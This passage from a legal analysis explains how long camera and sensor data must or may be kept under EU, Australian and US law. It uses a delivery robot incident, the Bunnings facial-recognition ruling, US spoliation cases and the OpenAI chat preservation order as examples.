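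In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the EDPB expects organisations to erase footage within a few days in most cases, and anyone who keeps it for longer than 72 hours needs a stronger justification. A small shop would normally notice vandalism the same day, so 24 hours is enough unless there is damage to pursue in court. The EDPB also accepts "black box" recording, in which the system deletes footage after a set time and people look at it only after an incident. It notes that watching live pictures without recording them is usually unsuitable for preserving evidence.

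This is close to a rolling log with a hold. A robot operator could use its complaint records to justify how long it keeps video. If 95% of complaints arrive within ten days, it has a good case for keeping video for ten days but a poor one for six months.

In May 2018, days before the GDPR took effect, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a collision between two cars, one of which had a dashcam that recorded continuously. The court held that the continuous recording broke data protection law, because a camera could instead use an event window, overwriting its footage and saving it only after a collision or hard braking. But it still allowed the driver to use the footage as evidence.

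Under its amended Article 2(7), the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, and both of the Act's six-month minimums apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR, in turn, allows an organisation to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it, so the two laws are compatible for most of the records an operator might keep.

| Record | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Object list without pictures, six months | Probably meets the logging duty | Easy to justify |
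| Compressed street video, a few days | Not required | Justifiable with a clear purpose and tight access |
| Compressed street video, six months | Not required | Hard to justify |
| Faces that led to a match, six months | Required | Justifiable because the law requires it, with tight access |
| Faces that led to no match | Not required | Very hard to justify beyond the comparison itself |

The duties to keep and to delete data conflict mainly over false matches. South Wales Police deleted the picture behind each alert within 24 hours, which protected people the software had wrongly matched. The six-month minimum would make this difficult for an EU force unless data protection law gave it a clear reason to delete sooner. On balance, storing these pictures securely is better for the people in them, because someone the police stop by mistake may need the picture to prove the mistake.

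The GDPR can require an operator to keep data. Under Article 18, a person who needs their data for a legal claim can demand that the organisation restrict its use rather than delete it. A pedestrian can therefore require the operator to keep a robot's video if they phone while it is still in a 24-hour log, but not if the robot has already discarded it.

### Bunnings and four milliseconds of memory

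Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, tried a version of the argument that privacy law does not apply to an operator that discards every frame. Between November 2018 and November 2021, its cameras captured the faces of people entering more than 60 stores. Software turned each face into a feature vector and compared it with those of known offenders and others whom Bunnings considered a threat. If there was no match, the server deleted the data from its working memory after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

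In 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, arguing that it had never "collected" the unmatched faces for a record. The tribunal rejected this argument on 4 February 2026. It treated the working memory as a record and set no minimum time that data must exist to count as collected. The faces counted because Bunnings had captured them in order to compare them. The vectors computed from the faces also counted, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* explains, so an operator cannot avoid the law by keeping vectors instead of images.

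The tribunal still sided with Bunnings on the most important point, accepting that it could scan faces without consent because it reasonably believed this was necessary to deal with violence and theft by repeat offenders. The fast deletion helped Bunnings because it limited what a hacker could steal and because nobody could regenerate the faces afterwards. But the tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not told customers clearly enough about the scanning and had not carried out a formal privacy assessment.

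The Commissioner did not appeal. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* stresses that the law's safeguards cover even data that a system keeps "for mere milliseconds". New Zealand's regulator had reasoned the same way about a trial by the supermarket group Foodstuffs, which deleted 99.999% of unmatched images within a minute. Buddle Findlay's *When A Millisecond Matters* says the regulator treated deletion as a safeguard for the people scanned, not as a reason to say that no data had been collected.

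The GDPR supports a similar conclusion, although the Australian ruling does not bind European courts. Its definition of processing includes collecting and erasing data and sets no minimum duration. The delivery robot's four frame buffers hold each picture for about 133 milliseconds, 32 times as long as Bunnings held a face. The robot's operator therefore has to comply with the GDPR when people are identifiable in the frames, even though it never stores the frames.

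The tribunal was less careful about evidence of accuracy, accepting that the system worked well partly because it had produced many matches and alerts. Like the police figures in the Bridges case, this count leaves out everyone the system missed, so a planted test would have been better evidence.

### Lost evidence in US courts

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic data. In its current form, which dates from December 2015, it applies only if all of these are true:

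- The party should have preserved the data because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one.
- It lost the data because it failed to take reasonable steps.
- Nobody can restore the data or replace it from another source.

If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge may impose severe penalties only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data. These penalties are presuming that the data was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, and deciding the whole case against the party. Carelessness is not enough, and the judge in the Key Largo case made a similar distinction when she ordered Tesla to pay costs but refused harsher penalties.

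The rule does not require anyone to create a record, so a duty to record has to come from another source, such as a safety regulation. An operator that keeps a day of video and forgets to preserve it under a legal hold may face a penalty, while one that never stores a frame has lost nothing it had a duty to preserve. Court rules on lost evidence therefore give a cautious company a reason to record less.

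Two older cases show what this can mean for data that exists only briefly. In Convolve v. Compaq (2004), a New York case about disk drives, engineers at the drive maker Seagate tuned drives while watching an electrical signal on an oscilloscope screen. Each adjustment replaced the previous reading. Convolve wanted Seagate penalised for not saving the readings. The judge refused, because saving them would have taken "heroic efforts" and Seagate had never had a business reason to keep them, even briefly. He also noted that Seagate had not violated any order to preserve them.

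Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell (2007) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Film studios had sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films, and wanted to know which files visitors requested. The site had switched off its logging, so the requests existed only in the server's working memory. A California magistrate judge held that data in working memory is electronically stored information, and ordered the site to start saving the requests and hand them over with the visitors' internet addresses masked. The operators objected that their server was in the Netherlands and that Dutch privacy law prevented this, but the magistrate judge rejected this argument. A district judge upheld the order.

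The two decisions are consistent if past losses are treated separately from future ones. The California judge also declined to penalise TorrentSpy for requests it had already lost, since its operators had believed in good faith that they did not have to save them. She ordered the site to save only future requests. She stressed that parties do not have to preserve working memory in every case, and that her order depended on the importance of this data and the lack of credible evidence that saving it would be a heavy burden.

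TorrentSpy blocked American visitors that August instead of logging them. It lost the case in December 2007, after the court found that its operators had deliberately destroyed other evidence.

Neither ruling binds other courts, and both predate the current rule. The reasoning about burden is also dated. In 2004, saving every reading on an oscilloscope would have interrupted the engineers' work. A robot can save 14 seconds of compressed video in 14 megabytes without anyone noticing, so an operator today would find it harder to argue that preserving the data takes heroic efforts.

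### The OpenAI preservation order

The largest recent order of this kind concerned chats with ChatGPT. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that users who got the chatbot to reproduce the publishers' articles might delete the evidence. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

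OpenAI called the order a threat to its users' privacy and appealed, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored none of their data.

The duty ended after about four and a half months. In October 2025, Wang approved the parties' agreement to let OpenAI resume normal deletion for data from 26 September onwards, except for certain accounts the publishers had flagged. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

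The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in November, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, so it included no new conversations from the months when the preservation order was in force. A random sample of ordinary records was apparently enough for much of what the publishers wanted to know. Courts therefore have good reason to consider sampling before they order a company to stop deleting everyone's data.

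### Which rules cover the delivery robot

The operator of the robot that clipped the cane broke none of these rules by discarding the frames. In the United States, its duty to preserve evidence probably began at four o'clock, when the pedestrian phoned. The frames had been discarded an hour earlier, so a judge would have no basis for penalizing the operator for their loss. But the operator still had the software, the settings, the record of the robot's movements and the lens. If the operator let the robot install an update that night and kept no copy of the old version, it would have lost evidence it should have preserved.

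The robot's legal class in Europe is uncertain, but it is most likely a machine under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, because the new UN rules for automated vehicles do not cover it. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, so Article 12 of the Act will not bind the robot's maker directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 for machines whose AI counts as high-risk.

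Whether the robot's AI counts depends partly on whether its detector is a safety component. The definition includes components with a safety function and any component whose failure endangers people. A detector that misses pedestrians endangers people, so it meets the second test even if it has no safety function. Its maker could argue that it has none because it is there for navigation, and the Omnibus states that a system intended only for automation or convenience has no safety function. However, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational safety, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples of AI that affects safety.

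The AI is high-risk only if the machine also needs an outside body to check it before sale. Under the Machinery Regulation, this depends on whether a safety function relies on "self-evolving behaviour" from machine learning. A detector that keeps learning on the street clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that stopped learning at the factory does. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still in draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by Paul, Weiss.

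Even if the robot is high-risk, the new requirements may not cover every company that controls its logs. The Commission has to carry over Articles 12, 19 and 73, which bind the provider, but it does not have to carry over Article 26, which binds the deployer. A supermarket that buys robots and controls their logs might therefore have no duty to keep them, while a company that builds and runs its own robots would.

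The Machinery Regulation has its own logging rules, which start much sooner. From January 2027, a new machine must be able to keep a record of the safety software installed on it for five years after each upload. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it must also record data on its safety decisions and keep it for a year. An investigator needs the version record for a replay. But both records exist only to let a national authority check that the machine meets the rules, and the pedestrian has no right to see them.

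A new EU directive on product liability may help the pedestrian more. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. If someone with a plausible claim sues over an injury or a broken cane, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective.

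A manufacturer that never stored the frames has none to disclose. But the court must also presume a defect if the pedestrian shows that one is likely and the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, which would be much easier with the frames. The prospect of being sued in European courts could therefore encourage robot makers to keep some frames, although the American rule on lost evidence discourages it.
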